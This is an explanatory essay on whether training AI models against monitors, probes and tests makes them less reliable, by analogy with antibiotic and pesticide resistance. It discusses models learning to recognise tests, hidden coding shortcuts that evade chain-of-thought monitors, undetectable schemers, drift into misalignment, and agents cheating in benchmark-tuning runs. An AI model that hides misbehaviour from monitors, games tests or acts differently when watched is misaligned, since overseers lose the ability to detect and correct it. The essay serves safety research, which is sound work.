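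Barzdukas and colleagues did get small language models to behave much like the simplified mixture. They first taught a model to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The questions were identical apart from the label. Then they used reinforcement learning on the A questions, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model used. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

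The model was still able to answer B questions, but training had selected the behaviour of refusing them. Three other models, one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. However, the researchers had deliberately put both behaviours in the models. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can select among behaviours a model already has, but not how often ordinary models have hidden misbehaviour to select.

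### Organisms that evolved to pass a test

The computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered a similar problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and sometimes mutate. Muehlhauser quotes the account in *Treacherous turns in the wild* (2021) from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such cases.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Organisms could also copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and he needed to keep that from confounding the results. So he had the system pause after every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

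Copying rates held steady at first, as the researcher intended, and then began to climb. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. The test therefore measured no improvement, although in the main environment the organisms copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

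Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its surviving descendants could still use the task to copy themselves faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

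These programs were far too simple to understand that someone was testing them, so concealment can evolve without any intention to deceive. The case is close to pesticide resistance because it involves a real population, random mutation and many generations. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts one model. But Ofria first tried making the test more realistic, as a developer might on finding that a model behaves differently in tests, and this was not enough.

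### Many rounds of testing

Developers also select between models by reusing data, designs and trained parameters from those that did well, so a trait that helps a model pass its tests could spread from one generation to the next. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explores this with a population of simulated models that each carry a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a test signal, which measures how good it looks to an evaluator, and a true value, which measures how good its effects are. A deceptive belief looks good to the evaluator but does harm. Models that score well on the test leave more copies.

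When the test signal matched the true value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs were left at the end. When the two were unrelated, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% of the total at the start to 35% at the end. Stronger selection made the population settle faster but had little effect on the deceptive share, which ended between 19% and 21% across the whole range Eicher tried. These results give some support to the idea that a poor test selects for deception, but very little to the idea that stronger selection on the same test makes the outcome worse.

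In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters and gave the benign and deceptive clusters the same average test signal, so the test couldn't favour either. Selection mostly removed the neutral beliefs, which scored lower than both. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32% at the end. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, and some beliefs from the neutral cluster would have fitted that description from the start.

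Eicher also tried to repair the tests. Evaluators who gradually got better at judging true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores fell too. Tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value when Eicher used them alone. Combining both methods with random mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering test scores.

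The simulation is most useful for showing which assumptions produce which results, and its numbers are not forecasts for real models. It assumes that models pass on separate beliefs with fixed values, and that a harmful belief puts a model at a disadvantage only through the test. If harmful beliefs also made models worse at their work, for example, selection could remove them without relying on the test.

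#### Undetected faults accumulate

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) considers AI systems that start out well behaved and change a little with every update, or as their long-term memory grows. Developers check for misbehaviour and correct what they find, but systems that go wrong undetected accumulate because no one corrects them.

Suppose that between one check and the next, 2% of well-behaved agents go wrong, and that one in ten of those goes wrong in a way no check can detect. Developers restore every agent they catch to good behavior. After 100 checks, about 18% of agents are misbehaving undetected, and after about 350 checks, half are. Over those 350 checks, the share of agents caught at each check falls from 1.8% to 0.9%, and developers could easily mistake that decline for progress.

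A constant 2% is probably too pessimistic. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how quickly they went wrong and whether anyone could detect it. Checks removed many of the agents that went wrong quickly, and their replacements resembled the remaining agents, which tended to be more stable. The share of well-behaved agents therefore fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The damage depended heavily on how many very stable agents there were at the start.

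Barzdukas and colleagues produced a version of this cycle in a language model. They trained it to imitate three behaviours, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first, the model mostly followed the 2024 cutoff. Retraining on 2025 questions moved it to the 2025 cutoff, and retraining on 2026 questions then moved it to 2026. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. None of the three behaviours answered those questions, so selecting among them could not have fixed the failure. The experiment shows how developers could keep repairing the latest failure without preventing the next one if a model's existing behaviours all share a fault.

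Clymer and colleagues also built a very small model of gradient training, in which a detector rates the system's behaviour. Whenever the detector reports a fault, training slightly improves the behaviour but also biases the detector slightly towards higher ratings. These errors add up over many corrections until the detector reports good behaviour whatever the system does.

If the detector relies on something inside the model that the model also needs for its work, disrupting it should make the model worse at that work. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for distorting the detector, good behaviour no longer collapsed to zero. The penalty acts like a fitness cost of resistance. When it is large enough, training can keep using the detector without the detector losing its effectiveness.

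They themselves guess that the drift hypothesis is either false or harmless in practice. Existing models don't seem to become secretly misaligned when nobody selects against misalignment, and developers may improve their detectors faster than systems drift. They also fine-tuned two language models on neutral instructions and measured how often the models chose illegal ways to gain power. One hardly changed, while the other got worse and then better, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

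## The case that the analogy fails

An AI developer can keep a model exactly as it was when its safety was tested, whereas a hospital can't stop its bacteria from changing after a drug trial. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in a file that can be copied without altering them. If a model helps with 2 in 1,000 dangerous requests on a test, any copy with the same weights and settings should fail at about that rate for as long as anyone runs it.

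The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar objection in *What Does AI Want?* He points out that a moth's deceptive wing pattern spreads because it fools predators, whereas a released language model gains no descendants by fooling its users. Running a frozen model also leaves it unchanged, while treating malaria changes the parasite population.

This is correct for fixed weights, but few safety findings are applied only to the weights that were tested. People routinely assume they also hold for the next version. If the developer trained that version to pass the same test, selection may have made the old finding unreliable. Even without such training, the finding may no longer hold because the model has changed, just as a crash test result may not hold for a redesigned car.

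Attacks also keep changing after a model's weights are frozen. Users try many wordings to get past a safeguard, share the ones that work and drop the rest. These wordings meet Lewontin's conditions for selection: they vary, people copy them, and some succeed more often than others. A safeguard that blocked 99% of attacks in its first month could block a much smaller share a year later, even if the weights stay the same. This selection among attacks is arguably closer to drug resistance than anything that happens in training.

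### Breeding rather than natural selection

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like breeding animals than like evolution in the wild, because developers choose the training data, define the reward and decide which version to release. They were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that competition will therefore favour selfish, power-seeking systems.

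They accept that AI meets the conditions for Darwinian evolution, but point out that poodles, which people breed selectively, meet them too. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In a standard case, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring. In AI, engineers make large planned changes, and a good idea can spread between unrelated systems. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide what continues.

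Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, so many breeds have become meek. Likewise, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could select systems for lethality just as people have bred dogs to fight. But Boudry and Friederich think blind selection for selfishness becomes a serious danger only if AI systems "go feral" and copy themselves without human control.

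Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* applies this to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the better ones produce more versions. He counts this as breeding, despite its resemblance to evolution, because people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce.

However, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will select for ways to escape it, as antibiotics and pesticides select for resistance. In their April 2026 paper, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they add that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect whether people could control them, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might affect this.

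Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about language models because, as he and Friederich acknowledge, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and more advanced systems may well have one.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) raise a narrower objection that matters more for safety tests. They argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Boudry largely agrees, but says dog breeders also worked for millennia without knowing any genetics.

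His answer is a fair defence of breeding, but he concedes the point that the comparison with resistance depends on. A breeder who keeps only the dogs that don't bite in her presence may get gentle dogs or dogs that bite when she is away. Darwin knew that breeders get traits they never chose. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, he called this unconscious selection and gave it a fundamental role in the history of domestication.

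Boudry also argues that deception puts a model at a disadvantage, because AI companies retrain models that deceive people. But they can do this only when they notice the deception. He and Friederich say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without designers responding to it, but a monitor with a blind spot would be one.

Charles Ofria had complete control over his digital organisms' environment and deleted the ones that failed his test, yet the population evolved to pass it. Those organisms copied themselves, so Boudry might not call this breeding. But the test failed because of what Ofria couldn't see, and more power to delete organisms would not have helped. The breeding argument is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it gives little reason to expect a test to stay reliable when developers train against it.

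### Changing the cause of a behaviour

An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones unchanged, but a training penalty can change whatever inside the model led to the misbehaviour. If a coding model takes both open and hidden shortcuts because it has learned a general tendency to do whatever passes the checks, a penalty for the open ones might weaken that tendency and reduce both.

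The engineer Eric Drexler describes a related difference in *The Resource Frame* (2026). A dead organism contributes nothing further to evolution, but even failed intermediate states in AI training carry information that improves the next step.

The outcome depends on how much penalising open shortcuts also discourages hidden ones. In the earlier coding example, hidden shortcuts earned 1 and honest work averaged 0.5. If the penalty discouraged hidden shortcuts as much as cutting their reward by 0.6 would, they would in effect earn 0.4, less than honest work. But this protection would probably fade as open shortcuts became rare, because the developers would have few left to penalise.

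#### Nanda on proxies

Neel Nanda works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, at Google DeepMind. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training pushes a model towards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the behaviour developers want. Developers already train on ratings of a model's output, and he sees no reason in principle to allow that but forbid training on its internal states. Whether training on internal states is safe depends on facts that nobody has yet established, so he wants more research before anyone decides.

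He also explains why a detector might still work after being used in training. Developers could use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states for signs of deception, to penalise the model when it seems deceptive. Training tends to take the easiest route to a high score. The probe therefore has to be very robust if fooling it is the only way to score well, but if honest work also scores well, fooling the probe only has to be harder than learning to be honest.

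A model trained against a detector can escape the penalty by giving up the misbehaviour, which is what its developers want. An antibiotic kills a susceptible bacterium whether or not it would have harmed the patient, so becoming harmless does not protect it. This difference is probably the best reason to doubt that training against a detector must make the detector less effective, as overusing a drug does to the drug. The argument applies only where honest work can earn a competitive score, so it is weakest for tasks that are very hard to do honestly and easy to fake.

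Nanda worries more about retraining the probe every 100 steps to keep up with the model than about leaving it fixed. Retraining may produce a model whose internal states no probe can read, whereas developers who leave the probe fixed can probably train a working new one afterwards. He doesn't know whether training against one probe would also spoil other tools for reading a model's internals, which would be the AI version of cross-resistance.

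*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a reply in which Bronson Schoen argues that a developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its chain of thought, and then its internal states. If the developer trains on the internal states and the bad behaviour stops, there is nothing deeper to check, and the model may just have learned to disguise those states. Nanda answers that there are many ways to read internal states, some of which may still work when others fail.

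#### Clymer on propensities and capabilities

Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, proposes that "propensities flip faster than capabilities", meaning that what a model tends to do changes faster than what it is able to do. Dropping a bad habit may take only a few examples, whereas becoming sneakier in a robust, general way may require new capabilities, which usually take many training steps to learn. If so, training against the misbehaviour that developers catch could remove it before the model learns to hide it.

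This is a hypothesis from a project proposal, and Clymer doesn't think earlier experiments settled it. In one, the behaviour that survived training was so simple that even GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could have learned it. In another, training still rewarded the misbehaviour that was hard to catch.

He proposed starting with a model that often misbehaves in simulated real use but seldom in tests. Researchers would find the few tests in which it misbehaved, train it on good responses to those, and measure how often it still misbehaved in simulated use. They would repeat this with settings that were easier or harder for the model to tell apart from tests.

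Even if Clymer is right, the hypothesis offers less protection as models improve. A model that can already recognise tests, or leave a plan out of its written reasoning, needs no new capability to hide what it is doing. Switching from open to hidden misbehaviour would then also be a change in propensity, and might happen as fast as switching to honesty.

### When there is nothing to select

Training can't reward something a model never does. If a hidden shortcut occurs in one attempt in a million, a training run of 100,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never producing one. Some hidden behaviours may also be too hard for a given model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* mentions an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained against monitors of both its code and its reasoning did not learn to use its reasoning to hide sabotage better.

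However, it is hard to show that a behaviour is absent. If engineers carefully check 1,000 attempts and find no hidden shortcuts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In the coding example, hidden shortcuts that started at 0.3% would overtake honest work at about time 11, not much later than the 8.7 if they started at 1%. SDHI resistance spread in Brazilian soybean rust even though early samples had shown no sign of it.

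Language models are also unlikely to lack variation. They learn from human writing, which contains much lying and scheming, and Drexler notes that they can reproduce such patterns when the context calls for them. Some concealment is also simple. A model that usually writes down its plan to cheat will sometimes leave it out by chance, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning will miss the shortcut. The argument that models lack variation is therefore stronger against elaborate deception than against simple omission.

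### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Many reinforcement learning methods include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new model gives every output the same probability as the starting model did and grows as the two diverge. Training then aims for the highest value of:

average reward − β × KL divergence

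where β is the strength of the penalty. For a mixture of fixed behaviours, the best possible result is:

ln(w₁/w₂) = ln(w₁(0)/w₂(0)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

This is the straight line from the simplified model of training, with 1/β replacing time, where w is a behaviour's share and r is its reward. The mixture therefore shifts only as far as it would have by time 1/β without the KL penalty, however long training continues.

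In the coding example, a β of one-third would hold the model where it was at time 3, when hidden shortcuts made up 5% of attempts. The nearest parallel in farming is a refuge, whose susceptible insects keep diluting resistance. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports some experiments that support the idea, in which a strong KL penalty favoured honesty over evading a lie detector.

But the penalty slows useful learning too, so developers who want a model to gain new skills have a reason to weaken it. They also can't easily tell how strong the penalty needs to be. With a β of one-sixth, hidden shortcuts would settle at 20% of attempts while the monitor flagged only about 1%.

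The limit also applies only to one round of training. If developers use the trained model as the starting point for the next round, the shifts add up, and hidden shortcuts reach 53% after three rounds with a β of one-third. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects alignment training with a KL penalty to fail eventually in models that never stop learning, because they will drift too far for small corrections to bring them back.

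### Where AI is worse off than medicine

An AI model may be able to tell a test from real use, whereas a malaria parasite can't tell a clinical trial from ordinary treatment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If a later version recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, although the model behaves no better in real use. The test has become less valid because the model got better at recognising tests, even though nobody trained the model against it.

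Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that works out how people are selecting it and hides its motives. They reply that such an AI would already need selfish motives, so its deception can't explain where selfishness comes from, and that such a sudden deception would not be Darwinian. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes the test more reliable. A model might also behave better in tests without selfish motives, if training rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that looked like tests.

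A model update can also spread much faster than drug resistance, which usually takes years and so gives laboratories time to notice it. Unless the developer releases the update gradually, a hidden fault can reach every user on the same day, which may leave no time to detect it while only a few copies are affected. The same speed helps with repairs. A developer who has kept the old weights can restore the previous model, whereas doctors cannot return gonorrhoea to the drug susceptibility it had in 1990.

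Hiding may not have a fitness cost either. Cefixime resistance faded once English doctors stopped using the drug, but hidden misbehaviour might persist. In the coding example, hidden shortcuts are about 20 times as common as open ones by time 6. If the developers then removed the monitor's penalty, both kinds would earn the same reward, so the ratio would stay at 20 to 1 however long training continued. If open shortcuts instead earned 0.1 more than hidden ones, they would take another 30 units of time to catch up.

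Models that hide their reasoning probably do perform worse on hard tasks. Current models struggle to do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes, so a model that kept a complicated plan out of its chain of thought might carry it out badly. But a simple shortcut needs no such reasoning, and a model may be able to leave it out of the text without performing any worse.

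Developers can also aim training directly at a detector, whereas bacterial mutations arise whether or not they help against a drug. When developers include a probe's score in the quantity that training minimises, the algorithm can calculate which small changes to the model would lower the score. Nanda says this gives training a strong signal about how to break the probe. If they use the score only in the reward, training has to find such changes by trial and error, though Nanda doesn't know how much harder that makes breaking the probe.

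### Feature by feature

The analogy with biology fits best when developers keep training a model against the same imperfect monitor, and worst when the model's weights are fixed.

| Biological feature | AI counterpart | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms vary | A model's attempts at a task vary | Partly: all the attempts come from one set of weights |
| Offspring inherit traits | Updated weights carry behaviour into later attempts | Partly: training also learns from failed attempts |
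| Resistant organisms survive treatment more often | Undetected misbehaviour earns more reward than detected misbehaviour | Holds if the monitor's flags reduce reward |
| A few organisms are resistant from the start | A model sometimes hides its misbehaviour from the start | Partly: likely for simple omissions, doubtful for elaborate deception |
| Mutations are undirected | Attempts vary by chance, but training calculates its updates | Fails, most clearly when training can work out how to lower a probe's score |
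| Treatment kills organisms without reforming them | A penalty changes the model | Fails: the penalty may remove the cause of the misbehaviour |
| The population keeps evolving while the drug is in use | A released model's weights can stay fixed | Fails for fixed weights, though attackers can still adapt |
| Nobody controls which pathogens reproduce | Developers choose the data, the reward and the version they release | Fails, but developers can select only on what they can observe |
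| Resistance to one drug can protect against others | Training against one detector may spoil others | Unsettled |
| Resistance often has a fitness cost | Hiding a plan may make a task harder | Partly: the cost may be zero for simple shortcuts |
| A refuge slows resistance | A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point | Partly: the limit moves if developers reset the starting point |
| Resistance spreads over months or years | An update can reach every copy in a day | Fails: there is less warning, but repairs are faster |
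| Organisms can't recognise a trial | A model may recognise a test | Fails: a test can lose validity without any selection |

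## The view that decay depends on whether the evidence is used in training

Developers who catch a model misbehaving can train it against the test that caught it, or throw it away and build another. The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that this choice determines how much a later pass on the same test is worth, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells his main example.

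A company has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend and doesn't secretly work against them. Only 10% of the ideas yield an aligned model. The company also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If it trained 1,000 models from ideas picked at random, 100 would be aligned and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

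Now the company adds the test to training, so that models lose reward for failing it. MacDermott assumes that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to its parameters to pass. Training makes that change, and nearly all 1,000 models pass, but still only about 100 of them are aligned. The probability that a passing model is aligned therefore falls back towards 10%. The 50% follows from arithmetic, but the 10% is a guess about what training would do, as MacDermott acknowledges.

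He compares this with trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob uses the same sentence but first puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The first person to read the poster looks up the translation.

Discarding failed models is still selection, but it lacks heritability, one of Lewontin's three conditions. The models vary and some pass more often than others, but a new model built from an unrelated idea inherits nothing from earlier ones. Each model therefore faces only one round of selection, however many the company discards. In training, each step starts from the result of the last one, so small advantages accumulate.

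A single round still changes what the test can find. In MacDermott's example, one misaligned model in ten could pass at the start, and every misaligned model left after the test can pass. If those models pass because of a blind spot in the test, running it again won't expose them.

### When throwing models away doesn't help much

MacDermott also gives a weaker case. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The company would need seven such tests that fail independently to raise that chance above 50%.

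His 50% also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. The same people usually think up all the ideas on a list, so the ideas may share a mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fifth of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. On average, 10% of the ideas still work, but a company that keeps trying until a model passes gets an aligned one only 35% of the time. If it has already discarded ten models, the probability falls to 19%, because so many failures suggest that none of the ideas work.

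Retrying is also expensive. Only 18% of the models in the original example pass, so the company would need five to six full training runs on average to get one that passes. A company that could afford only two runs would have no passing model about two-thirds of the time.

### How a test wears out when developers only read the scores

Real developers choose what to try next by looking at how earlier models scored, not at random. This brings back a kind of inheritance even if no score is ever used in training.

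Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the effect in AI systems that improve themselves. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts what type of forest covers a piece of land. The researchers judged every change on the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples, then used 50,000 separate examples to check which accepted changes had really helped. Under the existing methods they compared, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements.

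They trace such mistakes to three causes. Picking the best of eight candidates favours those that scored well by luck. Testing for 200 rounds creates many opportunities for lucky scores. And when each round's results influence the next round's proposals, the proposals start to fit the particular examples in the test. Only the third cause comes from reusing examples, so the first two would remain even if every round used new ones.

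Their remedy is to tell the system only whether it may keep a change, never the score, and to demand stronger evidence as the test ages. Even a string of yes-or-no answers carries some information. After t − 1 rounds with up to K candidates each and p accepted changes, the number of possible histories is:

C(t − 1, p) × K^p

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which rounds ended in an acceptance. The method divides a fixed allowance for error among all the comparisons that these histories could lead to. If δ is the share left for the current comparison, the smallest improvement it can reliably detect is about:

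√(2d × ln(2/δ)/n)

where n is the number of test examples and d is the share of them on which the old and new versions get different results.

With 10,000 examples, eight candidates, a total error allowance of 5% and a d of 10%, the method can detect an improvement of 1.2 percentage points in the first round. By round 100, after five accepted changes, it can detect only improvements of at least 3.1 points. Detecting a 1.2-point improvement at that stage would take about 66,000 examples. In the experiment, the method accepted no false improvements, and the final program came within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

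Small tests become unreliable fastest. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), an attacker that saw only audit scores made up to 8,000 queries to a set of 200 examples and overfitted to it in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores or drawing a fresh subsample for each query prevented this.

Ordinary research seems to do less damage. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that studies of ImageNet, a long-running image recognition benchmark, and of Kaggle prediction contests found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. This is reassuring about people who submit a few entries in good faith, but less so about automated agents that try thousands of variations.

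All these remedies protect against a lucky fit to particular test questions, but not against a blind spot. If a monitor can't detect a hidden shortcut, it will miss the shortcut on new questions too, no matter how careful the accounting for reuse is.

### From the reward to a single final check

A detector can be used in many ways that fall between training on it and consulting it once. The table lists them roughly from the most pressure on the detector to the least.

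| How developers use the detector | What reaches later training |
|---|---|
| Training calculates how to lower the detector's score | A direction of change at every step |
| The score is part of the reward | A number for each attempt |
| Developers choose training methods or data by the score | A number for each trained model |
| Developers find and fix the cause of a detected fault | Their diagnosis |
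| Developers discard a failed model and start from an unrelated idea | A pass or fail for each model |
| Developers check one finished model before release | Nothing, unless the result shapes a later model |

The order is only approximate. A diagnosis can remove the cause of a fault, but if developers only close the loophole they caught a model using, the effect may be close to that of a penalty, as Mowshowitz warned. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests asking a judge model to describe the misbehaviour in general terms, then training on the principle that the misbehaviour violated. The hope is that the principle also covers versions of the fault that the detector misses, but checking this would require a different detector.

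In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the middle of this range. They asked AI agents to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small language models. For each fault, five agents worked for up to 48 hours, repeatedly inventing a training method, applying it and checking the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train on them.

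For all ten faults, the method that scored best also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. But when the agents had only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over. So tuning against tests can produce real improvement, at least for faults like these, but several different tests seem to be necessary.

The experiment also shows how a held-out test can stop being held out. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to study further, so they needed a separate set of simulated conversations as the clean test of that method. They also found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, in ways such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score and building training data to imitate the benchmark.

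### When training on a detector might be worth it

Never training on a detector preserves its value as evidence, but may leave the fault it detects in the model. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives a way to weigh this tradeoff. It sorts the models a company might end up with into aligned models, weak schemers (whose deception the monitor can catch), and strong schemers (whose deception it can't).

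Suppose a training run has a 60% chance of producing an aligned model, a 30% chance of producing a weak schemer, which the monitor can detect, and a 10% chance of producing a strong schemer, which it cannot. Training against the monitor removes the weak schemers. If the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers stays the same, the chance of an aligned model rises to 86%, but the chance of a strong schemer also rises, to 14%, because some runs that would have produced a detectable schemer now produce an undetectable one.

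The hope is that training does better than this because the lesson generalises. Let R be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. Training lowers the chance of a strong schemer only if:

R > 1 + P(weak schemer)/P(aligned)

In this example, R has to be above 1.5. If the model had a 30% chance of being aligned and a 60% chance of being a weak schemer, R would have to be above 3. Training against the monitor is more dangerous the more often it catches scheming. More examples may make the lesson clearer when they all come from one model, but when they come from many separately trained models, it is more likely that at least some of those models would learn to hide their scheming.

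The same formula applies to MacDermott's example, in which 10% of models are aligned, 81% are misaligned and detectable, and 9% are misaligned and undetectable, so R would have to exceed 9.1. His pessimistic assumption, that training turns every detectable model into an undetectable one, amounts to an R of 0.1. The disagreement over whether to train on detectors is largely about the value of R.

The formula also shows a risk in throwing models away. A company that retries until a model passes raises its chance of ending up with an undetectably misaligned model from 9% to 50%. Retrying is still an improvement if the company would otherwise have released its first model regardless of the result, but it may not be worth the risk if the company would otherwise have released nothing.

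R leaves out the detector's value for measuring alignment, which one commenter on the post considers the most important reason not to train on it. Bayes' rule can quantify that value. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of an aligned model's chance of passing to a misaligned model's. In MacDermott's example, that ratio is nine. If training made the test useless, it would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% for a passing model to be as likely to be aligned as before. If training left a ratio of three, 25% would be enough.

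The break-even point is much lower for a company that has little money and will release a model regardless. If it does two training runs and releases the second model when neither passes the test, the released model is aligned only 17% of the time. Training that ruined the test but raised the share of aligned models to 20% would do slightly better. But the company could no longer tell a model with an even chance of being aligned from one with a 1% chance, which matters a great deal if anyone is willing to cancel a release.

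Whether to train against a fault also depends on the kind of fault. Another commenter defends training against faults that are frequent and individually minor, such as a model doing deliberately poor work. Developers gain little from watching the same failure repeatedly, and fixing it may let them trust the model with more safety research. Losing the detector is much worse when the fault is rare and could be catastrophic.

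### How many tests to hold back

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that training on every available detector could be acceptable if the detectors are diverse enough. Commenters objected strongly. One wants developers to keep at least one test, and ideally several, that they never train on, and to avoid training on anything remotely similar. Another would accept having no held-out test only as an emergency measure.

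The post replies that parents don't avoid teaching their children how to behave just to preserve a way of testing them. This is true, but parents have plenty of other evidence. Teachers, neighbours and other children see how a child behaves when the parents are away, and what they see serves as a held-out test.

Neel Nanda questions how useful it is to keep a test out of training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he points out that nobody has established that tools for reading a model's internal states work well enough to audit it, and he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. Keeping a poor detector out of training protects little. But it is hard to find out how good a detector is once it has been used in training, so his doubts are a better reason to test these tools soon than to train on them.

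The number of tests matters less than whether they fail in the same cases. If two tests each miss 10% of misaligned models, only 1% get past both when the tests fail independently, but 10% do when both tests miss the same models. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests training against some monitors and evaluating with others, which would give a rough estimate of R, though it warns that the result might not carry over to unmeasured situations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that freshly trained probes still worked on models trained against earlier ones, which is some encouraging evidence that tests closely related to those used in training can remain useful.

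*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a stricter rule proposed by the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers would keep some data and interpretability tools out of training and abort the whole process if any of them indicated a problem. They would also give more scrutiny to models that had gone through more rounds of adjustment. Like the rising standard of evidence that Sun and colleagues use, this is based on the idea that every correction makes the tests slightly less reliable.

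### Which resistance-management practices carry over

Medicine and farming had early evidence of resistance, an advantage that AI developers may lack. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023), a report for the research group AI Impacts, compares early efforts against antibiotic resistance with efforts against the risks of advanced AI. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that patients who took too little of it could make their microbes resistant. Researchers had already seen resistant infections during trials in 1942 and reproduced resistance in the laboratory.

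Feedback on policy came far more slowly. Britain restricted penicillin sales in 1947 and allowed antibiotics in animal feed in 1953, but an official report called for a partial ban on that use only in 1969. Stewart thinks this was fast enough to avoid the worst outcome because resistance also developed slowly. Stewart concludes that feedback was much better, and scientists agreed much more, on antibiotic resistance than on AI risk.

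Stewart was writing about superhuman AI, which nobody could study in a laboratory. Researchers can now train existing models against a detector and observe the results, so they have something like the laboratory feedback of the 1940s. Feedback from the field is still harder to get. When an antibiotic fails, the patient stays ill regardless of the laboratory results, but a model that evades its monitor may leave no sign that anything went wrong.

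This view weakens the case for scheduled retesting, the AI counterpart of surveillance. Retesting is useful only if the tests are new or at least unspoiled. A fixed schedule also suits AI poorly, because a model can change completely in one update and then not at all for months. It makes more sense to retest after each update, and to keep checking an unchanged model only against new kinds of attack.

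Record-keeping carries over well to AI safety. Laboratories can apply a new breakpoint to stored MICs, and developers who keep logs of what their models did can likewise search them again with a better monitor. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists this among several suggestions for dealing with a scheming model. Developers can also create an equivalent of the baseline samples that pesticide regulators ask for by saving a model before they train it against a monitor and measuring what the monitor misses.

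Held-out tests share some of the problems of reserve antibiotics. Doctors know less about drugs they rarely use, and developers may know little about how well a rarely used test works. The commercial temptation is also similar, because a company that uses its last held-out test to find a fault has a strong incentive to train the fault away and ship the model. But running a test does not change the model, whereas every prescription of a reserve drug exposes bacteria to it. A test becomes less informative only through what developers do with the result, which they can control.

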